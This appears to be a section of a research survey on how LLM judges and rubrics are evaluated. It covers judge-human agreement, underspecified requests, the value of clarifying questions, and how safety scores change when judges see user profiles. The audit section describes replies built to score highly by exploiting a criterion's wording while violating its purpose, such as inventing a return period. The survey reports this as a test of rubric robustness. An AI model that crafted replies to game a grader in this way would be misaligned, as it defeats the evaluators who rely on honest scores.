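One way to try to improve a rubric without human labels is to find the criteria that judges disagree about and make them clearer. Han and Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), using five judges from three companies. They split each rubric into small criteria and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the ones on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random.

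On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646. With the control edits it was 0.572, so the gain depended on which criteria the model rewrote. But the judges' scores came no closer to those of the experts who had rated the summaries. The rank correlation between the judges' average scores and the experts' was 0.501 with the original rubric and 0.494 with the clarified one. The control edits gave the highest correlation, 0.516, though this could be chance.

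The procedure had no clear effect on HealthBench or on a set of chats about assigned topics. On HealthBench, the model had rewritten only 5 of 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the cases.

Clearer criteria can make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. Suppose a summary must cover "the important points". Three judges take this to mean all the main points, and two take it to mean the single most important one, as the human raters do. On summaries where the difference matters, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of judges agree, and 2 of the 5 judges match people. If the editor changes the criterion to "all the main points", all five judges agree with each other but none matches people. If it picks the other meaning, they all match people. Without human labels, the editor can't check which meaning the raters used.

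Judges can also share preferences that people don't have. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on questions in eight Indian languages:

| Quality | Correlation between judges | Between people | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
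| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with each other. On task quality, where raters could check specific requirements, the figure was 88%. Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share.

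The wording of a criterion may be one reason judges make the same errors. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's verdict can be partly predicted from the text of the criterion, without the reply. This doesn't prove that judges ignore the reply, because some criteria are easier to meet than others, but they could all be using the wording as a shortcut.

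Disagreement between judges is still useful for finding unclear criteria. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels, or the original instructions to the raters, to decide what those criteria should mean.

### Checking a rubric against human preferences

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, show how to audit a rubric that applies to many requests. The audit has four parts:

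- **Form:** does each criterion cover one observable thing, with a clear scope?
- **Reliability:** do the scores stay similar across judges, repeated runs and rewordings?
- **Fit with preferences:** does a judge using the rubric pick the replies people preferred?
- **Resistance to tricks:** how often does a reply get a high score by exploiting a criterion's wording?

For the last part, one model writes replies that should score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. For example, under a vague rubric that asks for helpful and factual replies, a fluent answer might score well even though it invents a 60-day return period for a shop that allows 30. A reply counts as a successful trick if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10 and another model confirms the violation. Human annotators found that model's labels correct 72.7% of the time, so the resulting success rates are rough.

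The researchers audited rubrics from six methods on four sets of human preferences, and no method was best on every measure. Rubrics from AgentEval produced the most agreement between judges (an alpha of 0.58). Those from Auto-Rubric had an alpha of only 0.32 but matched people's choices slightly more often (68.7% against 68.2%) and were slightly harder to trick.

PReMISE also generates its own rubrics from preference data, and the audit found two weaknesses in them. Some criteria separated replies without predicting which one people preferred. Length is a typical example, since replies often differ in length but the longer one may win only half the time. Selecting criteria by how often they favored the preferred reply raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The rubrics were also easy to trick, with attempts succeeding 46.4% of the time. Rewriting them, for example by capping the score of replies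 with a certain fault, cut this to 36.0% and barely changed agreement between judges. But it didn't improve accuracy, so a developer has to check for both problems.

With these repairs, all six methods matched people between 67.5% and 68.7% of the time, so the choice among reusable lists made little difference to accuracy. A smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the repaired PReMISE rubric than with no rubric.

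### Criteria that change during grading

Even human-written criteria aren't fixed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners develop automatic checks for a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them discover what their criteria were. The researchers called this criteria drift.

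Some practitioners added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Two others reinterpreted their requirement that every extracted entity be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. One of the two kept giving bad grades to outputs they no longer considered bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

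A rubric written entirely in advance can therefore miss faults that its author would recognize immediately. But revising it in response to particular outputs may fit it too closely to them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also observed people changing their criteria after seeing outputs, and asks whether they were discovering what they wanted or just reacting to those examples. RubricBench's annotators couldn't react to particular replies because they never saw them, and their criteria still worked well.

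A reasonable compromise is to draft the rubric, grade about 20 replies with it, revise it, and then freeze it. The developer should regrade the early replies with the final version, because scores from different versions aren't comparable, and test that version on replies that weren't used to revise it.

### What a better rubric buys

When everyone who makes a request wants the same thing, a better rubric mainly helps the judge catch polished replies that miss an essential requirement. Such replies are common in RubricBench, where human criteria raised accuracy by more than 20 points. On ordinary pairs of replies, a strong judge may gain almost nothing from a rubric and can lose accuracy if it writes its own. Developers with limited expert time should use it to identify the few requirements that the judge overlooks rather than to write a long checklist.

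When users want different things, experts cannot resolve the disagreement by spending more time on the criteria. In the 2024 study, one practitioner wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", and another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the hashtag. Both received the same automatic check, which looked only for the "#" character. Its results matched one practitioner's grades but not the other's.

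## What a judge cannot know when the request leaves out the user's situation

The question "Is coffee good for you?" is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out facts on which the best reply depends. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contextualized Evaluations* that a reply about antioxidants and alertness could be unacceptable for someone with certain health conditions. A context-blind judge is given only the request and the replies, so it has to give the same verdict whether the user is a healthy student or someone with high blood pressure.

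### The ceiling on a context-blind judge

Suppose reply A lists coffee's benefits, reply B warns about blood pressure, and a share p of the people who ask this question would prefer A. If the judge picks A, it is right for a share p of them. If it picks B, it is right for 1 − p. If it picks A at random with probability q, it is right on average for

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

which always lies between p and 1 − p. So the judge can be right for at most max(p, 1 − p) of the askers.

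A better rubric doesn't raise this limit. It can include a criterion about blood pressure, but the judge still won't know whether this user has a blood pressure problem. Graded examples, averaging and a stronger judge model don't raise the limit either. At best, they help the judge find the reply that more users would prefer.

If p is 0.70, 0.95 and 0.50 for three pairs of replies, the ceilings are 70%, 95% and 50%, and the best possible average is (0.70 + 0.95 + 0.50) / 3, or about 72%. A developer who saw 72% agreement with users might start rewriting the prompt, even though no context-blind judge could do better on these pairs.

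Information about the user can raise a judge's maximum accuracy. Suppose a quarter of users have high blood pressure and 90% of them prefer response B, while 90% of the others prefer response A. Overall, 70% of users prefer A (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70), so a judge that doesn't know each user's blood pressure can do no better than to pick A every time and be right for 70% of them. A judge that does know can pick B for the first group and A for the second, and be right for 90%.

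Ratings from *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, give a rough idea of how low the ceiling can be. Five raters compared each pair of designs. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen rater 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 74.1% of the time. This figure is probably too high for a larger group, because five people can't split evenly. Even five raters choosing at random would give 69% by the same calculation. Some of the disagreement may also come from carelessness, which no information about the raters would remove.

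### How common underspecified requests are

Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 requests from five sets that researchers use to test chatbots, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena and 57 from MT-Bench. GPT-4o labeled 76.2% of the requests as open-ended, 18.7% as subjective, 18.3% as missing essential information and 1.9% as ambiguous, and a request could have more than one label. Three models then judged whether each request needed more context. All three judged that 1,881 requests, or 53%, did.

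That count is generous, because the question in the prompt was whether context would help in giving a useful response. Context would help with many requests where the same reply would still be best for nearly everyone.

The figure is much lower when only cases where people disagreed are counted. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several raters had compared the same replies. Excluding cases with only slight preferences, raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and traced about a fifth of the disagreements to requests with more than one valid interpretation. That comes to roughly 5% to 8% of all pairs.

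The true share is probably higher, because other causes of disagreement can also depend on the user's situation. Raters often disagree about how long a reply should be, and sometimes about how technical. A beginner and an expert who ask about Schrödinger's cat might well want different explanations.

A judge's ties are a weak sign that people disagree about a pair. On the first dataset, a judge using the Arena-Hard prompt named a winner on 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed about and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. On the second, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. A developer therefore can't find the underspecified requests just by looking for ties.

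### Giving raters the missing facts

Malaviya and colleagues supplied the missing context as follow-up questions and answers. For the coffee question, one pair might be "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Models wrote up to ten questions with possible answers for each request, and GPT-4o chose a consistent set of answers to describe one imaginary user. People who checked a sample judged about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

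The researchers then compared three pairs of chatbots in three settings:

- **No context:** the chatbots and the raters see only the request.
- **Informed raters:** the chatbots still see only the request, but the raters also see the questions and answers.
- **Informed raters and chatbots:** the chatbots see them too, so they can write replies for that user.

Five models judged each pair of chatbots, and three people rated each of 100 examples per pair and setting. Agreement was the average share of raters who gave the most common verdict. When only the raters got the context, agreement among the models rose by 8 to 11 points, including a rise from 68.0% to 78.3% for GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. When the chatbots also got the context, one of the three human increases was significant,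 from 66.0% to 74.7%. The human samples were small, so context may have a real effect on people that the study couldn't reliably detect.

The win rates changed more. Each cell below gives the first chatbot's share of wins and then the second's, with ties making up the rest:

| Chatbots | Raters | No context | Informed raters | Informed raters and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
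| | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | Models | 47.4–47.1 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can reverse rankings. Their main example is GPT-4o, which lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash without context and beat it when both raters and chatbots had context. But giving context to the raters alone did not change which chatbot human raters preferred in any of the three pairs. Their preference changed in two pairs once the chatbots also rewrote their replies, which may only mean that GPT-4o and Gemma were better at adapting to a described user. It doesn't show that raters without context had misjudged the original replies.

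The model raters were more easily swayed than people. Informing them alone changed which chatbot won in all three pairs, although one pair had been practically tied. In two pairs, the gap between the chatbots moved about 22 points for the models and 2 points or less for people. In the third, Claude against Llama, it moved about 10 points for the models and 12 for people.

More surprisingly, the informed models agreed with people less often about which chatbot was better. Models and people picked the same winner in two of the three pairs without context, in one when only the raters were informed, and in all three when the chatbots rewrote their replies. Three pairs are far too few for a firm conclusion, but this is another case where judges came to agree more with each other without clearly agreeing more with people.

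The judging prompt may be partly responsible. The context-blind prompt asked only which response was better. The context-aware prompt had the judge check whether each reply took account of every follow-up answer, then choose the one that took account of more of them. The models therefore got both context and a checklist, and either could have changed their verdicts. A checklist also encourages the judge to give a preference for bullet points the same weight as a heart condition. It may explain why the models' ties fell from between 6% and 8% to under 1%, while people declared more ties in two of the three pairs. The human raters also had to check each follow-up answer, but they may have found it easier to ignore trivial differences when giving their overall preference.

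The human raters in the study also judged replies to questions that weren't their own. They had to imagine what a made-up user would want, so their verdicts are observer ratings.

### Tests in which context decides the answer

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these problems in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* by having GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of replies along with two contexts that favored opposite replies. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the food industry. The first is better for a nutrition class and the second for a business competition.

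By design, each reply wins in one of the two contexts, so a judge that doesn't see the context can't beat 50% on average. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.2% without context. It scored 90.1% when a short criterion stated what mattered, but only 74.8% when the prompt described the user's situation and the judge had to infer what mattered. People who checked 100 samples of each kind matched the intended answers 97% and 95% of the time, respectively, so the judge was missing something that people could usually see.

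The paper also gives a formula that separates the two ways a judge can go wrong. Let Δ be how much better reply A really is than reply B for the user's true context c, and let Δ̂ be the judge's estimate. If the judge assumes context ĉ instead, then

error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the error the judge would make even with the true context. The second is the extra error from assuming the wrong context. Suppose B is 4 points better than A for a coffee drinker with high blood pressure. If the request mentioned the condition, the judge would estimate 3 points. Because it doesn't, the judge assumes a healthy user and rates A 2 points better. The first term is 1 and the second is 5. A better rubric could remove the first error, but to remove the second, the judge has to find out about the condition or guess it correctly.

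More recent work confirms that judges need context but also shows that they can misuse it. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses around users' values and preferred styles. The best judge's accuracy rose from 42% with no context to about 75% with a full user profile. With only the relevant facts, it exceeded 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions.

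Information about the user can also push scores in arbitrary directions. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), three reward models, which are trained to score replies, graded the same replies with different user profiles attached. When the profile described a distressed, vulnerable user, one model's scores rose and the other two models' scores fell. A change in score isn't necessarily a mistake, since a reply can suit one user better than another, but these opposite changes can't all be correct for the same user and the same replies.

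### When generic criteria are enough

When nearly everyone who makes a request would prefer the same reply, a judge does almost as well without knowing the user's situation. Pitis and colleagues found this on Preference Bench, where most requests are unambiguous. GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without context and 86.0% with it.

Ignoring the user can be an advantage when developers train a judge. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows mathematically that a model that treats all users alike may need fewer training examples to reach the same accuracy. But when users disagree, a model that can tell them apart can reach a lower error, sometimes a much lower one.

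In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models reached 70% to 75% accuracy without seeing the user's profile, partly because many users wanted things that most people want.

But a high average can hide errors that always fall on the same people. If p is 0.95, the judge is right for 95% of askers and wrong for the other 5% every time they ask. To see who those people might be, Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary replies suited different users. The replies appeared to best suit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings supported this only partly, with a correlation of 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income.

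### Criteria that reward asking or covering several cases

Generic criteria can do more than pick the most popular answer. Even if the request leaves out whether the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure, a judge can check whether the chatbot asked. HealthBench already has criteria for seeking missing context. A judge can also credit a reply that says coffee is fine for most adults and then explains what to do if you have high blood pressure. Both kinds of reply can serve people with and without high blood pressure, and a judge can apply both criteria without any information about the user.

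Without such criteria, judges seem to undervalue clarifying questions. In the study of divided raters, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a judge score replies to underspecified requests from 1 to 10. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Length bias may account for part of the gap, since replies that cover several interpretations are probably longer. The researchers also checked the 50 requests in WildBench, another chatbot benchmark, that seemed most likely to divide people. Six of these were underspecified requests where a chatbot had asked for clarification, and the chatbot that asked lost in five of them.

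Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters undervalue clarifying questions because they usually see a single reply, and a question looks incomplete next to a full answer. A question's value only becomes clear after the user responds, so the researchers simulated the rest of the conversation. For each request, they took several users who each expected a different answer, had a model write each user's response to the clarifying question, and then had the chatbot answer. They scored the question by the share of users who got the answer they expected, and a direct answer by the share of users it satisfied immediately.

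For the coffee question with p at 0.70, a direct answer could score at most 0.70, while a good clarifying question could score 1. If the two scored the same, the direct answer was preferred, which discouraged needless questions. Three small chatbots trained this way gave answers that matched users' expectations better, by 4 to 5 F1 points, than when they were trained with ordinary single-reply grading. The study used short factual questions and simulated users, so the gain might be different for advice about health or travel.

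A rubric can also list the facts missing from each request. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes training in which the chatbot loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking about something irrelevant. It gains 0.8 for asking about at least one missing fact and 1 for asking about all of them. This rubric is task-specific, since the list changes with the request but not with the user. Someone still has to work out which facts matter, and models often miss essential requirements when they write rubrics without help.

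### What each remedy costs the user

A reply that covers every situation takes longer to read, and the user has to find the part that applies to them. This is fine when one fact matters, but three yes-or-no facts make eight combinations, and Malaviya and colleagues' requests averaged about nine follow-up questions each.

Asking a question takes the user's time. Suppose a right reply is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts c. If the question uncovers the deciding fact, asking is worth 1 − c, while answering immediately is worth at most max(p, 1 − p). With c at 0.1, the chatbot should ask when p is 0.70 or 0.50 and answer directly when it is 0.95. This would raise the average for the three pairs from 0.72 to (0.90 + 0.95 + 0.90) / 3, or about 0.92. The calculation treats all wrong replies as equally bad. If a wrong reply could put someone in the hospital,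 the question may be worth asking even when p is 0.95.

People seeking health advice often seem willing to spend extra turns answering a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version designed to ask for context. They found the second more helpful and better tailored to them, although its conversations were longer (4.51 turns on average against 3.69). In a direct comparison, they had no clear preference on efficiency or on which one they would use next time. The second chatbot also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, so users didn't have to wait for one, which may have contributed to its ratings. In an earlier round, when the chatbot's questions appeared inside long answers, only one of ten participants answered them directly.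 Some hadn't noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical.

Clarifying questions can also make users more likely to accept a faulty reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions, and the chatbot tailored its reply to their answers. Some replies broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the user needed it within one. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time reading the replies (55 seconds against 81), accepted more of them unchanged (60% against 46%), and accepted more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%).

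Some of this extra trust was justified, because the replies did fit their preferences better. But they accepted faulty replies more often when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). A criterion that rewards clarifying questions should therefore come with a separate check that the final answer meets the user's stated requirements, since the user may be less likely to check.

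A chatbot could avoid both the extra reading and the extra questions by using what it remembers from earlier conversations. But the user would have to let the company store facts such as their blood pressure, and trust that those facts are still correct.

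## How safety ratings change when the judge sees the user's circumstances

A judge that knows nothing about the user can rate a reply as safe when the advice would hurt the person who asked, which is a worse mistake than picking the less popular reply. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users. A judge without information about the user can't spot such a response, and the same lack of information limits how often it can agree with users. Two studies measured the problem by having one judge rate the same replies with and without a description of the user.

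### The same advice with and without a profile

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots' advice on health and personal finance in *Safe for Whom?* They had GPT-4o turn Reddit posts into questions that anyone might ask, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive, and kept six questions for each of eight themes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the questions with no information about the user.

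People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advising then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Each client's profile covered 14 facts, including age, income, health and family situation. The researchers kept three profiles for each vulnerability level within each theme.

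The judge, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be, and how adequately it used safeguards such as warnings and advice to see a professional. It then combined these scores into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). With the context-blind prompt, the judge rated how safe the advice was for someone asking the question. With the context-aware prompt, which added a user profile, it rated how safe the advice was for that user.

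| Subject and chatbot | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

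When the judge saw the profiles of highly vulnerable users, the average safety score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for every chatbot and both subjects. In every row, the score without a profile lies between the scores for low and medium vulnerability. Without a profile, the judge therefore rated the advice roughly as it would for someone with few problems.

One question was how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans. The chatbot suggested eating a bit less, walking more, weighing in once or twice a week and measuring the waist every two weeks. The judge gave this reply a 5 when it saw no profile. One of the invented clients was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. Regular weighing and a calorie deficit could trigger a relapse in someone like her, and when the judge saw her profile, it gave the reply only a 2 or 3. Only the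 last line of the reply told people with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional.

The other published case is less convincing. A gig worker with $3,500 in credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the score again falls from 5 to 2 or 3. The researchers object that the reply tells him to put the money in savings, where it would earn less than his debt costs him. But the reply recommends this only while he decides, and its next step is to pay off credit cards. Their objection to the Treasury bills and retirement accounts it later mentions is stronger, since he avoids complicated apps. Still, such a low score looks harsh for a reply that contains the advice he most needs.

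### Can users close the gap by saying more?

Real users often mention their circumstances, which gives the chatbot a chance to adapt. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. With five facts, a user might mention their income, debts, savings, family and health before asking whether to pay off debt or invest.

The researchers added the facts in two different orders. For one, ten professionals per theme ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice. For the other, 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The order made no significant difference, probably because the two lists were similar. On average, the lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health themes and 3.75 for finance.

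When highly vulnerable users disclosed five facts about themselves, the gap between safety ratings made with and without their full profiles fell by about half or more in finance (from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9) and by over a third in health (from a little over 2 points to 1.3–1.4). Kempermann and colleagues emphasize the remaining gap and conclude that judges need full profiles even when users disclose a realistic amount.

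The gap appears to be the average absolute difference between the two ratings, so differences in either direction increase it. In finance, the two ratings of advice for medium-vulnerability users were about equal on average, yet the gap with five facts was still 0.4 to 0.5. Part of the 0.7 to 0.9 gap for highly vulnerable users is therefore probably ordinary variation between ratings.

The judging prompt may account for more of it. It let the judge subtract a point for a highly vulnerable user and add one for a user with strong resources. Because the deduction depends on the user, even a perfectly tailored reply would leave a one-point gap if the judge always applied it. The context-aware prompt also told the judge that the chatbot did not know the user's background. The researchers report using the same method for both experiments, so this statement apparently stayed in the prompt after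 it stopped being true.

Disclosure therefore seems to work better than the paper's conclusion suggests, at least when users mention the right facts. The rankings don't show whether users would do so, because they record what people expected to mention, not what they type. Even professionals sometimes disagreed about which facts matter. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their agreement was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits.

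*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) also supports disclosure. Eight models that handle both images and text gave safer responses on all five measures when they had the user's background. But the gains were largest on personalization and on connecting the user's situation to the risk, and a model could hardly have scored well on either without the background.

### Profiles built from real conversations

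Studies of invented clients can't measure how often this problem affects real users. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored each reply using a scheme adapted from Kempermann and colleagues, with up to five earlier turns as context. Each conversation received the score of its lowest-scoring reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. Without user profiles, the judge rated about one in five conversations high-risk.

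To build the profiles, GPT-5-mini read the user's messages in each conversation and extracted lasting facts relevant to health, such as chronic conditions, habits, mental state and family situation. It left out names and one-off events. Each conversation's profile combined facts only from that user's earlier conversations, so a diagnosis first mentioned in June could not affect the rating of a conversation in May. The profile represents what a chatbot with access to all those earlier conversations could have known, which may be more than ChatGPT had when it replied.

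The profiles may also contain errors. The extraction prompt treated everything in a conversation as describing one person, but only 46% to 64% of the health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. A child's asthma could therefore end up in the parent's profile. Even correct details may be irrelevant, as when a user with an ulcer asks about a child's diet.

Only 5,657 conversations, from 427 users, came after something that could go into a profile. The judge rescored these with the profile, and the published percentages imply roughly these counts:

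| | High-risk with profile | Not high-risk with profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk without profile | 1,510 | 150 | 1,660 |
| Not high-risk without profile | 1,030 | 2,970 | 4,000 |
| Total | 2,540 | 3,120 | 5,660 |

The share of conversations rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9% when the judge saw the user's profile, with increases of 13.4 to 16.6 percentage points in the four countries. About one in four conversations that had looked safe became high-risk, with little variation between countries (25.2% to 26.3%). Only 5.6% to 9.9% of the high-risk conversations in each country were no longer rated high-risk, typically because the profile showed that the user did not face the danger the judge had assumed.

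These rates don't apply to health conversations in general. The rescored conversations were riskier even before rescoring: in India, 29.3% of them were high-risk, compared with 21.5% of all health conversations there. Scoring each conversation by its lowest-scoring reply also makes long conversations look worse. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of a high-risk score, a conversation with ten replies has about a 40% chance of counting as high-risk.

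### One conversation under both ratings

A user in India wanted to tone their muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises, which work several joints at once. Without the user's profile, the judge identified only a minor risk of injury from poor form and gave the conversation a safety score of 6. The profile included a history of surgery on the small intestine. With this information, the judge noted that heavy lifting and core exercises could cause a hernia at the incision or internal tearing, and the score fell to 1.

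The scoring rules allow such a large fall. A reply should get a 6 or 7 if the likelihood of harm is at most 2, the severity at most 3 and the safeguards at least 5, and a 1 or 2 if likelihood and severity are both at least 5. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't report the component scores for this conversation, but likelihood 2, severity 3 and safeguards 5 would fit the first rating, and likelihood 5, severity 6 and safeguards 3 would fit the second. This prompt also allowed a one-point deduction for high vulnerability, which could have lowered the rating from 2 to 1 but could not have caused the rest of the fall.

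The surgery matters, but a 1 may be too low. A surgeon would want to know when the operation took place and how well the user had recovered, because someone who healed years ago may be able to lift safely. A conversation from Brazil is a stronger example of why context matters. The judge gave a 7 to ChatGPT's ordinary advice about growing closer to a relative. The score fell to 1 when the judge saw the user's profile, which recorded that this relative had abused the user in childhood.

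### Real danger or a harsher judge?

Neither study had clinicians or financial advisers rate the same replies with and without the profiles, so it is unclear whether experts would lower their ratings as much as the judge did. In the ChatGPT study, one of the two authors read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. But the judge had rated those conversations without seeing profiles, so this check doesn't cover the change in scores.

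A list of someone's problems might lower a judge's scores whatever the reply contains. Kempermann and colleagues' prompt makes this easy because it describes a 4 out of 7 for safeguards as "generic safeguards that don't account for specific vulnerabilities", and in the first experiment the chatbots could write only generic safeguards because they knew nothing about the user. The rules allow an extra point when safeguards score at least 5, so a reply whose safeguards score drops from 5 to 4 can lose that point. It can lose another through the deduction for high vulnerability. Together these losses could account for the entire 2-point fall for highly vulnerable users, even if the judge rates harm as no more likely or severe than before.

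Roy Chowdhury and Garimella address this objection more directly. They used identical descriptions of the component scores in both prompts, and all three components still moved toward greater risk. Likelihood of harm rose by 0.55 to 0.73 points, severity by 0.32 to 0.39, and safeguards fell by 0.39 to 0.49. Changes in the components explained 87.5% of the variation in how much the overall score changed, so a separate deduction could account for little of it. But a judge that became harsher after reading any list of problems would also change all three components in this way. The prompt may encourage such harshness, because the judge had to go through the profile before scoring and consider mostly the extra risks, barriers and constraints it created.

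The size of the changes is better evidence that the profiles matter. Of the 1,757 conversations that scored a 7 without a profile, 11.4% fell to 3 or below. These roughly 200 conversations are about a fifth of all those that became high-risk, and a one-point deduction can't explain them because each score fell by at least four points.

The changes also varied by topic. The share of fitness conversations rated high-risk rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, compared with 6 to 16 points for topics that already looked risky, such as symptoms and existing conditions. Fitness advice is harmless for most people but dangerous for a few, so the user's profile should matter most there. Topics that already looked risky had less room to get worse, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the original score. The odds of becoming high-risk were 3.2 times as high for fitness as for general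 health information, and 1.9 times as high for symptoms.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether judges use such information well. In *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026), ten experts rated 4,000 cases on how safe a chatbot's reply was for a particular student, given traits such as age, personality and emotional state. The average score from two model judges had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the experts' scores. Models can therefore rank replies fairly well by their safety for a given person, though their scores could still be too low overall.

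In most cases, Malaviya and colleagues' model raters reacted more strongly than people did to information about the user's circumstances. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, the reward models' scores moved in opposite directions when the models were given a distressed user's profile.

A mismatched profile would help separate the two explanations. The judge would rate each reply with no profile, with the right user's profile, and with the profile of an equally vulnerable user whose problems are unrelated to the advice. For the weight-loss reply, the mismatched profile could be that of the gig worker with credit card debt. If the score falls by 2 points with the teenager's profile and 0.3 with the gig worker's, most of the 2-point fall reflects the teenager's anorexia. If it falls by 1.5 with the gig worker's, the judge is mostly reacting to hardship in general.

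The test should leave out the deduction for vulnerability and include repeated ratings without a profile to show how much scores vary by chance. A clinician or adviser would still need to judge whether the final score is right.

### Judges that seldom change their verdicts

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite problem. They tested 13 judges, including three built specifically for safety, mainly on classifying user requests as safe or unsafe.

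In one experiment, researchers gave the judges explanations of slang, events or regional terms that their training data might not have covered. These explanations could make the right verdict easier to reach but never changed which verdict was right. On 194 English requests involving concepts from after July 2024, explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, they gave no consistent benefit, and the judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, presumably because their training data contained less information about those words.

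As a control, the researchers also shuffled the explanations so that requests came with irrelevant ones, much like a mismatched profile. The judges' scores barely changed. This is encouraging, but an irrelevant note about slang is probably easier to disregard than an irrelevant history of illness and debt.

Another experiment changed the definition of "unsafe". One version counted all mentions of self-harm as safe and all mentions of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version counted even neutral information as unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed only about 5%.

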